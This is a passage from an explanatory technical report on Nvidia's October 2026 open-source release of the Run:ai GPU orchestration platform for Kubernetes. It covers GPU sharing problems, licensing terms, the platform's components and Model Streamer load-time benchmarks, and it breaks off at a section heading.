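# Nvidia's Open-Source Release of the Run:ai GPU Orchestration Platform

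## Why AI teams share GPUs and what Kubernetes lacks

On 13 October 2026, the chip maker Nvidia published the source code of Run:ai under open source licenses. Run:ai is software for organizations whose teams share a pool of graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that train and run most AI models. It assigns AI workloads to GPUs, limits how much each team may use, and lets several workloads share one GPU. It runs on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs and manages programs across many machines. NVIDIA (2026) presents it as a tool for every stage of a model's life, from data processing and training to inference (running the finished model to answer requests).

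The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the nonprofit that hosts Kubernetes, describes how AI teams usually share GPUs in *Building an AI factory on Kubernetes* (2026). One team fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data), another serves inference and a third runs evaluations, all from the same pool. Teams share because GPUs are expensive and a single team's demand is rarely steady. A team with eight GPUs of its own might need thirty in the weeks before a release and two in the weeks after. Pooling evens out these swings, as long as the software managing the GPUs can move them between teams.

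### Memory and compute

A GPU can run short of memory or compute. Its memory holds the model and the data being processed, and many data center GPUs have 80 GB. Its compute is the amount of arithmetic it can do per second. Two programs competing for compute both slow down, but a program that requests more memory than is left gets an error and usually crashes.

CPUs are easier to share than GPUs, as Andrew Hillier, chief technology officer of the resource-optimization vendor Kubex, explains in a February 2026 KubeFM interview, *GPUs in Kubernetes don't share workloads like CPUs do*. The Linux kernel lets programs use CPU time that others leave idle, and slows them when the machine is busy. When main memory is tight, the operating system can free some of what it uses for buffering. A GPU has much less of this slack, and a model fails if it doesn't have enough memory.

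Training, notebooks and inference use the two resources very differently. A model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, fills 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Training it by a common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB, because the GPU must also hold the corrections to each parameter and running averages of past corrections. Intermediate results take up more memory. The job doesn't fit on one 80 GB GPU, so engineers spread it over several, often on several machines, and the GPUs exchange results at every step. Such a job can keep all of them busy for days, and it generally stops if one drops out.

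A notebook is an interactive session in which a researcher writes a few lines of code, runs them and looks at the result. The session keeps its data loaded between runs, so it may hold 10 GB of GPU memory all day while using the GPU's compute for only a few seconds at a time.

During inference, a model has to stay in memory even when nobody is using it, because reloading it would keep users waiting too long. Reloading can take tens of seconds or more, according to Cloud Native Now's *Kubernetes Wasn’t Built for GPUs. Make It Behave*. The compute load, however, rises and falls with traffic. Hillier says operators who want good performance have to size for the peak, so they pay for capacity that sits idle off-peak. Some models are too small to fill a GPU even at peak. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* gives the example of speech recognition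 and text-to-speech models, which occupy entire GPUs while using a fraction of the memory.

### How Kubernetes places a pod

Kubernetes manages a cluster, which is a group of machines called nodes. Each program is packaged in a container with the libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on any node. The smallest unit that Kubernetes places is a pod, which is one or more containers that run together on one node. A workload is the job or service the user wants to run, and it consists of one or more pods. A notebook is usually a single pod, while a large training run can have hundreds.

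To start a pod, a user submits a description of it, including the resources it needs, such as 4 CPU cores, 32 GB of ordinary memory and one GPU. The pod joins a queue. The scheduler, which matches pods to nodes, takes it from the queue and rules out every node that lacks the free resources or fails some other condition. It then scores the remaining nodes and assigns the pod to the best one, where an agent called the kubelet starts the containers. If no node qualifies, the pod stays in the Pending state and the scheduler tries again later, for instance when another pod finishes.

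The Kubernetes scheduler places pods based on the resources they request, regardless of how much they use. A pod that requested 4 cores counts as 4 cores even when it is idle. This waste is tolerable for CPUs because a user can request half a core, and a busy program can use CPU time that other programs on the same machine leave idle.

### The device plugin

Kubernetes contains no code for specific makes of GPU. The hardware vendor supplies a device plugin, a small program that runs on each node. As Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* explains, the plugin registers with the kubelet under a resource name, `nvidia.com/gpu` for Nvidia's GPUs, and sends it a list of the node's devices. The kubelet reports how many there are, and lowers the number available if the plugin marks one as unhealthy. When a pod that requests a GPU reaches the node, the kubelet calls the plugin, which returns the settings that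 give the container access to a specific GPU.

The scheduler therefore has only a count of GPUs per node. *Smarter GPU sharing* (Ramamanohara, 2026) describes GPUs in the plugin model as anonymous, countable integers, and a request for one GPU does not specify the device's memory. In a cluster with several GPU models, administrators work around this by labeling each node with its GPU type, by hand or with a helper program, and users select nodes by label.

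According to the documentation, GPU requests must also be whole numbers, Kubernetes will not allocate more GPUs than a node has, and containers cannot share a GPU. Kubernetes' *Schedule GPUs* adds that if a user specifies both a request (the guaranteed amount) and a limit (the maximum), the two must be equal. A user therefore cannot request a few GPUs and use more when they are free, as is possible with CPU time.

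Suppose a researcher opens a notebook that needs 10 GB of GPU memory, on a node with eight 80 GB GPUs. The pod's resource request has no field for gigabytes of GPU memory and doesn't accept fractions of a GPU, so the researcher requests a whole one. No other pod can then use the remaining 70 GB or nearly all of that GPU's compute, which the notebook leaves idle. If seven colleagues do the same, the node is full with only 80 GB of its 640 GB in use, and a ninth notebook stays Pending. The pods keep running after everyone goes home, so the node is still full in the morning.

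The same thing happens on much smaller machines. Kubo's *We Built an Edge AI Inference Stack on K3s* (2026), a vendor's blog post, describes a single-GPU device on which a second model would not start, even though the node had plenty of spare CPU and memory. The scheduler does not distinguish a pod that uses 0% of a GPU from one that uses 99%. An administrator can configure Nvidia's plugin to advertise one GPU as several, but this workaround has drawbacks.

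### Dynamic Resource Allocation

Kubernetes now has a second interface for requesting devices, Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), which lets users describe the device a workload needs instead of giving only a number of devices. DRA's core became generally available in version 1.34 in August 2025, according to Fairwinds' *Kubernetes 1.37 Is Here*.

Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation* sets out how this works:

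- The device's driver publishes an inventory, in objects called ResourceSlices, that lists each device with its attributes and capacity.
- The driver or an administrator defines DeviceClasses, which are categories of device that users may request.
- The user writes a ResourceClaim, which names a class and can add conditions, such as a minimum amount of memory.
- The scheduler looks for a free device that meets the claim and that an eligible node can reach. It takes the first that fits, records the choice in the claim and places the pod on a node with access to the device.

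A claim can also list fallbacks. The Kubernetes (2026) announcement of version 1.36 gives the example of a request for an H100, one of Nvidia's data center GPUs, or an older A100 if no H100 is available. Several pods can share a device by referring to the same claim.

Two DRA features would help with the 10 GB notebook, and both have been in beta and on by default since version 1.36. Partitionable devices let a driver divide a GPU into smaller logical devices on demand. Consumable capacity, which Kubernetes (2025) introduced with version 1.34, lets unrelated pods each take a share of one physical device under policies set by an administrator. With a driver that supports it, the notebook could claim 10 GB and leave 70 GB for others. Kubernetes would keep track of that allocation, but whether the notebook stays within its 10 GB depends on the driver and on how the GPU is shared.

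The move to DRA is still under way. Nvidia donated its DRA driver for GPUs to the CNCF in 2026, announcing the donation at the KubeCon Europe conference, and the Kubernetes developers say they want to move users away from device plugins. To ease the change, Kubernetes 1.37 made stable a feature that lets a DRA driver serve old-style requests (Kubernetes, 2026). Existing workloads can therefore run unmodified, but they still request GPUs in whole numbers.

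The Kubernetes documentation lists preemption as unsupported for DRA devices, which is a significant limitation in a shared cluster. Preemption normally lets the scheduler stop a low-priority pod to make room for a more important one. Without it, the more important pod waits until the other one ends or someone deletes it.

### What a shared cluster still needs

Teams that share GPUs on standard Kubernetes run into three problems. By default, the scheduler places pods one at a time, it cannot divide GPUs fairly among teams, and small workloads often receive whole GPUs.

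Placing pods one at a time works for a web service, where three copies out of four are still useful, but it can stall training jobs that need all their pods to start. For example, a cluster might have eight free GPUs and two queued training jobs, each made of six pods that need one GPU apiece. Either job would fit alone, but if their pods are interleaved in the queue, the scheduler may place four from each and run out of GPUs. Neither job can start without its last two pods, and neither releases the GPUs it holds, so all eight sit idle until someone intervenes.

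The remedy is gang scheduling, which starts the required pods of a workload together or not at all. Third-party Kubernetes schedulers, including Run:ai's, have offered it for years. The Kubernetes (2026) post on workload-aware scheduling reports that built-in gang scheduling reached beta in version 1.37. A user can now declare that a job needs, say, eight pods at once, and the scheduler queues the group as a single item. Without that setting, Kubernetes still schedules the pods one by one. Support for workloads made of several different groups, such as four workers and a driver that must start together, is only in alpha. The developers plan to make the basic version stable in 1.38, but organizations on older releases still lack built-in gang scheduling.

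Dividing GPUs fairly among teams is one of the hardest problems in cluster management, according to Ramamanohara, writing for Red Hat, which sells its own Kubernetes platform. Kubernetes lets an administrator cap the number of GPUs that each team's pods may request, but the cap is fixed. If the caps add up to the size of the cluster, the GPUs that one team leaves unused stay idle while another team waits. If they add up to more, whoever submits first gets the hardware, and a team that arrives later has no claim on its share. Priorities help a little, but they rank individual pods without accounting for what each team has already received. The standard scheduler does not offer the combination that administrators generally want, which is a guaranteed share for each team, permission to borrow spare GPUs, and a way to take them back when the owner returns.

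DRA has helped small workloads most, but only on clusters with a suitable driver and only when users request less than a whole device in their claims.

### Allocation and utilization

Allocation is the share of GPUs assigned to someone, while utilization is how much those GPUs are working. People often quote one as if it were the other, but the two can differ widely.

In a cluster of ten GPUs, four might run a training job that keeps them 90% busy, five might each hold one notebook and be busy 4% of the time, and one might be free. Allocation is then 90%, but average utilization is (4 × 90% + 5 × 4% + 0%) ÷ 10, or 38%. An administrator who looks only at allocation would conclude that the cluster is nearly full and might order more hardware.

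The five notebooks could instead share one GPU. At 10 GB each, they would use 50 GB of its 80 GB of memory and, if they did not slow each other down, keep it about 20% busy. That would leave five GPUs free. If a second training job used those five and also kept them 90% busy, allocation would rise to 100% and utilization to 83% on the same ten GPUs.

GPU utilization in inference workloads is often two to three times lower than what users request, according to KubeFM. The usual utilization metric also overstates how much of the hardware is in use, because it measures the percentage of time in which the GPU was running any work at all. A program that continuously uses a small part of the chip can therefore show 100%. Memory has to be measured separately, because an idle notebook can fill a GPU's memory while compute utilization is zero.

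## What Nvidia released and on what terms

Run:ai addresses three problems that teams face when they share GPUs on standard Kubernetes. Most of the platform was available only under a commercial license until October 2026 (Smith, 2026, *NVIDIA Hands Run:ai to the Open Source Community*).

Nvidia open-sourced the Run:ai scheduler in April 2025 and the full platform in October 2026. Both releases appear in headlines as the open-sourcing of Run:ai, but the 2025 headlines are about the scheduler alone.

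### From startup to open source

Ronen Dar co-founded Run:ai, an Israeli startup, in 2018 and was its chief technology officer until 2024, according to his Nvidia author biography, *Ronen Dar*. In April 2024, Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for a reported $700 million, according to ITPro's *Run.ai software will be made open source in wake of Nvidia acquisition*. Goodtech's *NVIDIA libère Run:ai*, a French article about the 2026 release, gives the price as €735 million, or nearly $800 million at 2024 exchange rates. The lower figure was the one reported when Nvidia made its offer.

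The purchase closed in December 2024, after a competition review by the European Commission. Run:ai then said it planned to open-source its software "to help the community build better AI, faster", according to Notebookcheck. The software worked only with Nvidia GPUs at the time, and ITPro reports that Run:ai intended to extend it to other hardware by open-sourcing it. When Nvidia announced the deal, it had said it would keep Run:ai's business model for the "immediate future".

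Nvidia released the first code in April 2025. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Open Sources Run:ai Scheduler* (2025) reported that the company published KAI Scheduler, the part of Run:ai that assigns pods to nodes and GPUs, under the Apache 2.0 license. Nvidia wrote in its own post that the scheduler originated in Run:ai and would still ship as part of the paid platform. Organizations could now run the scheduler for free but still had to buy Run:ai to get the rest, including the web interface.

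In March 2026 the CNCF accepted KAI Scheduler into its Sandbox, the entry level for experiments and early work. Rafay's *Advancing GPU Scheduling and Isolation in Kubernetes* (2026) describes this as the point where an Nvidia-governed tool became "a community-developed standard". That description is generous for a Sandbox project, and Rafay has an interest in promoting it as one of eight companies now building Run:ai into their own products.

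Nvidia released the full platform on 13 October 2026, about 22 months after Run:ai promised to open-source it. Nvidia made Run:ai part of DSX, its collection of designs and software for AI data centers.

### What the release contains

The main repository holds the source code of the whole platform. *NVIDIA Open Sources Run:ai Under Apache 2.0 for Kubernetes GPU Orchestration* (Razzaq, 2026) lists the repository's contents as the control plane, the cluster services, an installer, a command-line tool and an MCP server. The control plane is the central part, where users submit workloads and administrators manage resources and monitor what is running. The cluster services run on each Kubernetes cluster and add GPU-aware scheduling. People can use the platform through a web interface, the command line or an API.

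The MCP server connects AI assistants to the platform through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting such assistants to other software. With it, a researcher can ask a coding assistant why a job is stuck, and an administrator can ask which GPUs are free. The server is read-only in version 2.26, according to NVIDIA's *What's New in Version 2.26*, so an assistant cannot use it to start or stop workloads.

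Nvidia also publishes four components in repositories of their own, for organizations that want only part of the platform:

- KAI Scheduler decides which pods run on which nodes and GPUs, and in what order.
- GPU Fractioning Operator lets several workloads share one GPU, with a hard limit on the memory each may use.
- KAI Resource Management lets administrators set up departments and projects and give each a quota of GPUs.
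- Workload Map describes different types of AI workload in a common format that other software can read.

In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that installs and manages other software on a cluster. The fractioning operator also works with schedulers other than KAI, so a team can add GPU sharing without replacing its scheduler.

Workload Map is a Go library for tools that work with AI workloads on Kubernetes, such as dashboards and cost trackers. These workloads come in many types, including PyTorchJob for training and RayCluster for distributed computing, and each type arranges its pods differently. A tool would normally need separate code for every type. With Workload Map, someone describes each type once and every tool can use the description. The library adds nothing to the cluster and does no scheduling.

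The component is also called Karta, the name of its repository. The product documentation uses the same name for the descriptions, which it previously called Resource Interface. Version 2.26 can suspend a workload to free its GPUs, and later resume it, if the Karta description for that type of workload specifies how.

NVIDIA states that the integrated Run:ai platform contains code beyond the four components, so installing all four does not provide the full platform. The control plane is in the main repository. Two related open-source projects complement the platform. Model Streamer loads models faster, and Grove coordinates inference services made of several parts.

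### What the Apache 2.0 license permits

Razzaq and Goodtech both report that the full platform is licensed under Apache 2.0, an open source license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code without paying, including for commercial purposes.

A cloud provider could therefore take Run:ai, rewrite much of it and sell the result under its own brand. It would not have to publish its changes, but it would if the code were under the GNU General Public License. If it gives copies to customers, it has to include the license, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files it changed. These conditions don't apply if it only runs the software on its own servers.

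Under the license, everyone who contributes code also grants users a license to any of their patents that the contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that the software infringes a patent loses the patent license. The provider in the example may say that its product derives from Run:ai, but the license does not let it use Nvidia's names and logos as its own. The code comes without a warranty.

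Nvidia cannot take these rights back for code it has already published, because the license is irrevocable for users who keep to its terms. It could release future versions of its own code under different terms. Users could then keep using the last open version but would have to maintain it themselves.

Nvidia's announcement refers to the platform's "applicable open source licenses", in the plural. Large repositories often include code from other projects under different licenses, so a company that plans to ship Run:ai in a product should check the license files instead of relying on the headline.

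The Apache license also does not cover software outside the repositories. For example, the open-source operator makes memory limits on shared GPUs usable on Kubernetes, but the driver for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general programs on its GPUs, enforces those limits. Publishing the operator does not make the driver open source.

### The ready-built Community Product

Building the platform from source requires compiling about 50 services. Nvidia also offers a prebuilt version, which it calls a Community Product, on NGC, its online catalog of GPU software. This version comes with a Helm chart, a package that installs and configures programs on a Kubernetes cluster.

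The Community Product is free, but to download it from NGC, a user must accept Nvidia's Software License Agreement and its Product-Specific Terms for AI products. The source code on GitHub is under the Apache license, which clearly permits a company to modify and resell it. A company that wants to do the same with the NGC download would first need to check what Nvidia's agreement allows.

The release does not include Nvidia's enterprise support. If an upgrade fails, the organization has to fix it alone, ask other users for help or pay another company.

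As recently as July 2026, the same NGC collection was open only to subscribers. NVIDIA described Run:ai there as a product for organizations with Kubernetes expertise, typically with 16 GPUs or more. It advised against using the platform on a single node or for small trials, because installing and integrating it takes planning. The release removed the subscription requirement but did not simplify the platform, so a group with one eight-GPU server may be better off with KAI Scheduler alone.

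### What customers paid for, and what they can still buy

Before the release, customers could buy Run:ai in two forms. The self-hosted form ran entirely on the customer's own infrastructure. Nvidia aimed it at organizations whose security or data rules kept them from using a cloud service, and offered an installation package for sites with no internet connection. In the software-as-a-service (SaaS) form, customers connected their own clusters to a control plane hosted by Nvidia.

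Before the release, the list price on Amazon's cloud marketplace was $2,600 per GPU per year, according to AWS's *NVIDIA Run:ai* listing. At that price, a cluster of 100 GPUs cost $260,000 a year. Buyers may have paid a different amount, because Nvidia sold through private offers and required them to contact its sales staff. Lenovo Press' *NVIDIA Software Product Guide*, updated in January 2026, lists longer licenses of three and five years for use with one of Nvidia's server GPUs. These are also priced per GPU and available in both forms.

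Customers could also get Run:ai as part of NVIDIA AI Enterprise, a larger suite of paid software. According to the suite's documentation, NVIDIA added the SaaS version in July 2026, alongside the self-hosted one, with the same service commitments for both. The documentation still listed both in November, after the open-source release.

Nvidia now also offers a Support-Entitled Release, which its documentation describes as the version for organizations that require enterprise support and a service-level agreement, a contract that defines the service a customer can expect. According to Nvidia's product page, users can deploy the open-source platform, build with individual projects, or choose an option supported by Nvidia or a partner.

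Under its *Product Support Policy*, last updated in March 2026, Nvidia fixes critical and important bugs for supported customers for nine months after a version comes out. For the next three months it fixes only critical bugs, and then support ends. Each release, such as 2.26, counts as a major version, so customers have to upgrade at least once a year to stay supported. The control plane also has to be at least as new as the software on every cluster it manages, so administrators have to upgrade it first.

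Nvidia still sells and develops the paid Run:ai product, and there is no sign that it is winding the product down. NVIDIA's *End of Life Notices*, which lists parts of AI Enterprise that Nvidia is retiring, does not include Run:ai. One product on the list is Morpheus, a cybersecurity framework that Nvidia stopped supporting in January 2026. Nvidia refers Morpheus users to a public repository that it maintains on a best-effort basis, with no new features planned. It has announced nothing similar for Run:ai.

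### Features left out or retired

Nvidia calls the published code complete, and in its documentation it distinguishes the Support-Entitled Release by its support and mentions no extra features. This suggests that Nvidia did not hold back a premium edition, although it is not a feature-by-feature comparison. The source code does not include hosting, so an organization that used the SaaS version and wants to stop paying has to run the control plane itself.

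Nvidia is phasing out some features of the commercial product. The most important is its proprietary method of dividing a GPU among workloads. Smith and Razzaq both report that Nvidia has retired this method in favor of one built into CUDA 13.4. Existing customers still have the old method in version 2.26, and Nvidia plans to replace it in a later release.

To prepare for that upgrade, administrators will have to install newer versions of the CUDA driver and of the GPU Operator, Nvidia's software for managing GPUs on Kubernetes, on every GPU node. GPU sharing will stop working until both are installed, though other workloads will keep running. Nvidia advises customers to plan a maintenance window. Users will not need to change how they request a share of a GPU.

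Nvidia is also dropping GPU memory swap, which moves data from GPU memory to the machine's main memory so that workloads can share a GPU even when their data doesn't all fit. Its replacement, Snapshot, saves the full state of an idle pod, frees the memory it was holding and restores the pod later. *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026) announced Snapshot as a new component of DSX on 10 November, four weeks after the Run:ai release. Version 2.26 still fully supports memory swap.

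Third, Nvidia plans to remove Run:ai's built-in workload types for distributed training with TensorFlow, XGBoost and JAX. It is removing them because they rely on an older version of Kubeflow Training Operator, another open-source project, whose developers have deprecated that version. Nvidia's general rule is to keep deprecated features for at least two more versions.

Nvidia announced all of these changes to its existing customers, so they are part of the product's development, not a way to make the free version worse than the paid one.

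### Building and trying the code

A developer can try Run:ai on an ordinary computer without a GPU. Razzaq describes a local setup that runs on macOS or Linux and uses a single script. On Linux, it needs 16 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space. The script compiles the platform's roughly 50 services inside containers, then creates a five-node Kubernetes cluster with Kind, a tool that runs each node as a container on the same machine.

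A program called the fake GPU operator creates the cluster's eight simulated GPUs, which appear as Nvidia A10s. In its documentation for another product that uses a fake GPU operator, Nvidia recommends the real GPU Operator for production and says the fake one simulates the device plugins on the nodes. The simulation works because Kubernetes relies on the plugin's count and doesn't check whether the GPUs exist.

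This is enough to test how the platform makes decisions. A developer could recreate the deadlock described earlier, in which two training jobs of six pods each compete for eight GPUs, and check that KAI Scheduler starts one job and holds back the other. The developer could just as easily try out quotas, the web interface and changes to the code. But the simulated GPUs do no calculations, so a developer cannot use them to measure how fast a model trains or check whether two real programs on one GPU stay within their memory limits.

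The script installs Kubernetes 1.32.5, which predates the general release of DRA, so the default local cluster is a poor place to test that interface. NVIDIA also warns that a Kubernetes bug, fixed for the 1.32 series in 1.32.9, can leave training jobs stuck when a user resumes them after a pause. Developers who test this on the local cluster could easily mistake the bug for a fault in Run:ai.

To run real workloads, an organization needs a cluster with Nvidia GPUs, running either standard Kubernetes or Red Hat's version, OpenShift. Version 2.26 supports Kubernetes releases up to 1.36. The organization can install its own build, or accept Nvidia's download terms and use the Helm chart from NGC.

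## How a workload passes through the platform

A workload goes first to Run:ai's control plane and then to the services on one of the clusters. These services schedule workloads and set up the storage and network connections they need. According to Nvidia's *Overview*, one control plane can manage several clusters in different locations. The control plane runs in the organization's own data center in the self-hosted version and in Nvidia's cloud in the SaaS version.

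For example, a team that wants a model to answer customers' questions submits an inference service, which has to start, keep running and scale with traffic.

### Submitting the service

An example of such a request in Run:ai's older documentation specifies a container image, half a GPU and port 8000 for incoming requests. It also sets a minimum of one replica (a running copy of the service) and a maximum of two. The service scales on concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once, with a target of 80 per replica. If concurrency stays above the target for one replica, a second one starts.

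The team can submit a workload through a form in the web interface, with a typed command, or from its own program through the API. All three routes lead to the control plane, because the web interface and the newer command-line tool use the same API, according to Run:ai's *Overview* of its programming interfaces. Users could once submit workloads directly to the cluster in a Run:ai format, but the control plane's API replaced that route in version 2.18. The MCP server is read-only, so the team cannot use it to submit workloads.

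### What the control plane checks

The control plane confirms who the user is, often through the organization's single sign-on system. It also checks that the user's role allows them to submit workloads to the chosen project, which holds a team's users and GPU quota.

Next, the control plane applies the organization's policies, which can require a setting, supply a default or restrict the allowed values. For example, if an administrator limits inference services to four replicas, the control plane rejects a request for ten. Version 2.26 extends policies from Run:ai's own workload types to any supported type, though NVIDIA labels this experimental.

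A request that passes all these checks may still have to wait until the cluster's scheduler finds room for it.

### From the control plane to a running service

The cluster always opens the connection to the control plane, so a company that uses the SaaS version doesn't have to allow incoming connections from Nvidia's cloud. According to older Run:ai troubleshooting pages, a service called runai-agent uses this connection to bring information from the control plane to the cluster (*Runai Agent Pull Rate Low*), and another called cluster-sync uses it to send information back.

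The cluster services turn the request into Kubernetes objects for the pods and any storage, credentials and network endpoint they need. KAI Scheduler assigns each pod to a node and a GPU. The kubelet on that node downloads the container image and starts the container. Inside the container, an inference engine, which runs the model, loads the model's weights (its learned parameters) into GPU memory. The replica can't answer requests until the weights are loaded.

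While the service runs, the cluster reports its state and resource use to the control plane. NVIDIA states that only metadata and operational metrics cross this connection, and that models and user data stay on the cluster. In version 2.26, the web interface shows a workload's parts as a hierarchy. A user can open one part to see its metrics, pods and logs, or start a terminal session in it. The event history covers only the workload as a whole.

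### If the control plane cannot be reached

When the control plane loses contact with a cluster, it lists the cluster as "Disconnected". NVIDIA's overview does not describe what happens to workloads in the meantime, but the location of each part suggests an answer.

The team's service should keep answering customers, because its pods and network endpoint are on the cluster. The scheduler is also on the cluster, so it should keep placing queued pods and replacing failed ones. But nobody can submit new work through the web interface, the command line or the API. Quota changes don't reach the cluster, and the monitoring pages go out of date.

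Losing the internet connection is enough to cause this with SaaS, while a failed machine may cause it in a self-hosted installation. Run:ai's *High Availability* warns that Kubernetes can take some time to move pods off a node that has stopped responding, and that Run:ai is down until it does. Organizations that reserve nodes for the control plane should therefore reserve more than one.

### Workload Map

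The service in this example is one of Run:ai's own workload types, so the platform can already handle it. Many AI workloads use types from other projects. Kubernetes lets developers define new types of object, called custom resources, and add a program that creates the pods for them. For example, a researcher training a model on several machines can submit a single PyTorchJob, and the program creates the master and worker pods.

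Each workload type keeps the same information in a different place. For example, the number of workers is at `.spec.pytorchReplicaSpecs.Worker.replicas` in a PyTorchJob, but at `.spec.replicatedJobs[].replicas` in a JobSet, which is also used for training.

Workload Map's Karta descriptions save each tool from needing its own code for these differences. Run:ai relies on the descriptions itself. Without one, it cannot reliably schedule or monitor a custom resource, according to NVIDIA's *Defining a Karta*. The description of a PyTorchJob can contain:

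- the type's full name, which consists of its API group (`kubeflow.org`), version (`v1`) and kind (`PyTorchJob`)
- the conditions that mean a job is running, completed or failed
- the place to find each pod's specification, such as `.spec.pytorchReplicaSpecs.Master.template` for the master, and a way to tell master pods from worker pods
- the place to find the number of replicas
- the pods that the scheduler should start together
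- the fields to change in order to suspend or resume the job

A description needs only the name and the conditions, but each additional entry lets the platform do more. Tools can also use the paths to make changes, such as adding a label to every pod.

To add a new workload type, an administrator sends its description to the control plane's API, along with a priority and a setting for whether the scheduler may stop these workloads to make room for others. Many organizations won't need to write their own descriptions. The README for Run:ai's Karta project lists eleven ready-made ones, including those for RayCluster, KServe and the Milvus database. According to the README, the project has not reached version 1.0 and its API may change between minor versions, so tools built on the library may need occasional updates.

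### Suspending and resuming a job

If a PyTorchJob is using eight GPUs that another team needs for the afternoon, suspending the job frees them and keeps the job's definition on the cluster. Deleting the job would also free the GPUs, but someone would have to submit it again later.

The Karta lists the changes that suspend a job of this type and the changes that resume it. Each change gives the path to a field and the value to put there. For a PyTorchJob, the field is `.spec.runPolicy.suspend`. When a user clicks suspend, Run:ai sets this field to true, and the program that manages PyTorchJobs shuts down the pods. The Karta can also define how to recognize when a job is suspending (its pods are still shutting down), suspended or resuming, so that the web interface can show its state.

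To resume the job, Run:ai sets the field back to false. The new pods go through the scheduler again, so they may wait if the GPUs are busy. The contents of GPU memory are lost, so training continues from the last checkpoint, a copy of the model's state that the training program saved to disk. A job that saves no checkpoints starts from the beginning.

In version 2.26, the supported workload types include PyTorchJob, TFJob, RayJob and Kubernetes' own Job and CronJob, all of which are for work that eventually finishes.

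### Grove

A large language model may need an inference system made of several parts. One common design separates prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, from decode, in which it generates the answer token by token. The two stages use GPUs differently, so operators run them on separate groups of GPUs and adjust the size of each group. A frontend receives users' requests and passes them on. The system cannot answer requests if any of these parts is missing.

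Grove is a separate open-source project from Nvidia for describing such systems on Kubernetes. It works with Dynamo, Nvidia's software for serving models across many GPUs. Grove adds four types of object:

- A PodClique is a group of pods with the same role, such as the decode workers.
- A PodCliqueScalingGroup combines PodCliques that must grow and shrink together.
- A PodCliqueSet describes the whole system, including the order in which its parts start.
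- A PodGang tells the scheduler which pods to start together.

For example, one copy of a large model might need a leader pod and three worker pods, each with eight GPUs. If traffic rises, adding just a fifth pod wouldn't help, because a second copy of the model needs four more. With the leader and workers in one scaling group, Grove adds all four at once, and the scheduler either finds 32 free GPUs for them or leaves them waiting. The frontend is outside the group, so it can keep its single pod.

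Grove describes what the system needs, and a scheduler such as KAI finds the GPUs. The system's parts exchange large amounts of data, so they run faster on nodes with a fast network connection between them. Version 2.26 of Run:ai can link its map of the network to Grove's, and its API reports where in the network each part ended up.

### Model Streamer

An inference engine often loads a model from cloud storage by downloading the weights to the machine's local disk and then reading them into GPU memory. The GPU is idle during both steps.

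Model Streamer is an open-source library that reads the weights from storage into the machine's main memory, without first writing them to disk, and passes them to the GPU. It uses several threads that each fetch a different part. It can also help when the files are already on a shared file system, because the default loader reads them in a single stream. According to NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading*, this can leave most of a parallel file system's bandwidth unused.

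The library works without the rest of Run:ai. Users of vLLM, an open-source inference engine, turn it on with the option `--load-format runai_streamer`, and the SGLang engine also supports it. The weights must be in SafeTensors, the default format on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Microsoft's *Eliminate LLM Cold starts* (2026) compared the streamer with vLLM's default loader. The test used one Azure virtual machine with eight 80 GB H100 GPUs and an 80 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) network connection. (Razzaq's article incorrectly mentions eight H100 virtual machines.) The weights were in Azure's premium block blob storage in the same region. Microsoft loaded each of three models five times with each loader, always from a cold start. The table gives the average loading times, with standard deviations in parentheses. A GiB is about 1.07 GB.

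| Model | Size | Default loader | Model Streamer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15.0 GiB | 15.5 s (8.7) | 3.6 s (0.2) | 4.3 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.8 GiB | 42.3 s (26.0) | 12.8 s (1.1) | 3.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 232.8 GiB | 225.6 s (81.0) | 37.1 s (0.8) | 6.1 times |

Microsoft reports that the streamer held 80 Gbps, the full speed of the connection, while the default loader peaked at about 40 Gbps and fell to about 10 Gbps on the largest model. Dividing each model's size by its load time gives lower averages for the streamer, between 36 and 54 Gbps, so the load times probably include work besides the transfer.

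The streamer was at least three times faster on average than the default loader for every model, and its times were far more consistent. The exact speedups are uncertain because the default loader's times varied so much. Microsoft concludes that the advantage grows with model size, but the middle model gained least, and three models are too few to establish a trend. Microsoft also has a stake in the result because it helped develop the streamer's support for Azure storage.

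The gain depends on the storage. In an earlier test on Amazon's cloud, NVIDIA used the streamer to load a 15 GB Llama model in 4.9 seconds from S3, Amazon's object storage, and in 14.3 seconds from a general-purpose solid-state drive.

Faster loading matters most when traffic jumps. Software that adds replicas automatically often checks demand every 30 to 60 seconds. With the streamer, the largest model in Microsoft's test loads within about one such interval, while the default loader takes almost four minutes.

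However, loading the weights is only part of starting a new replica. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Where should LLM weights live on AKS?* timed startup on Azure's Kubernetes service, from requesting a new node with one A100 GPU to having a working replica of a 36 GB model. Startup took 13 minutes 35 seconds with the streamer, compared with 15 minutes 45 seconds when the engine downloaded the weights from Hugging Face to disk. The streamed transfer took only 80 seconds. About 65% of the streamed startup was spent setting up the node and initializing the engine, which the streamer does not speed up. Microsoft ran each method only once and treats the two-minute difference as a rough indication. A team that needs new replicas within a minute or two would have to keep a node running, at a list price of about $3,800 a month for the one in this test.

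## How the scheduler chooses where work runs

KAI Scheduler must assign a new replica a GPU before the replica can load its weights. The standard Kubernetes scheduler schedules pods one at a time, according to helayoty's *Kubernetes Scheduler Cycles and API Integration*. KAI instead works in repeated cycles. In each cycle, it considers all waiting and running workloads together, then decides which to start and whether to move or stop others to make room.

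By default, KAI tries four main actions in order: allocate, consolidate, reclaim and preempt. NVIDIA's *How the Scheduler Works*, which covers version 2.26, gives the same order as the company's 2025 description of the open-source scheduler. NVIDIA now has separate documentation for version 3.0, so some details may change.

### The snapshot and the order of jobs

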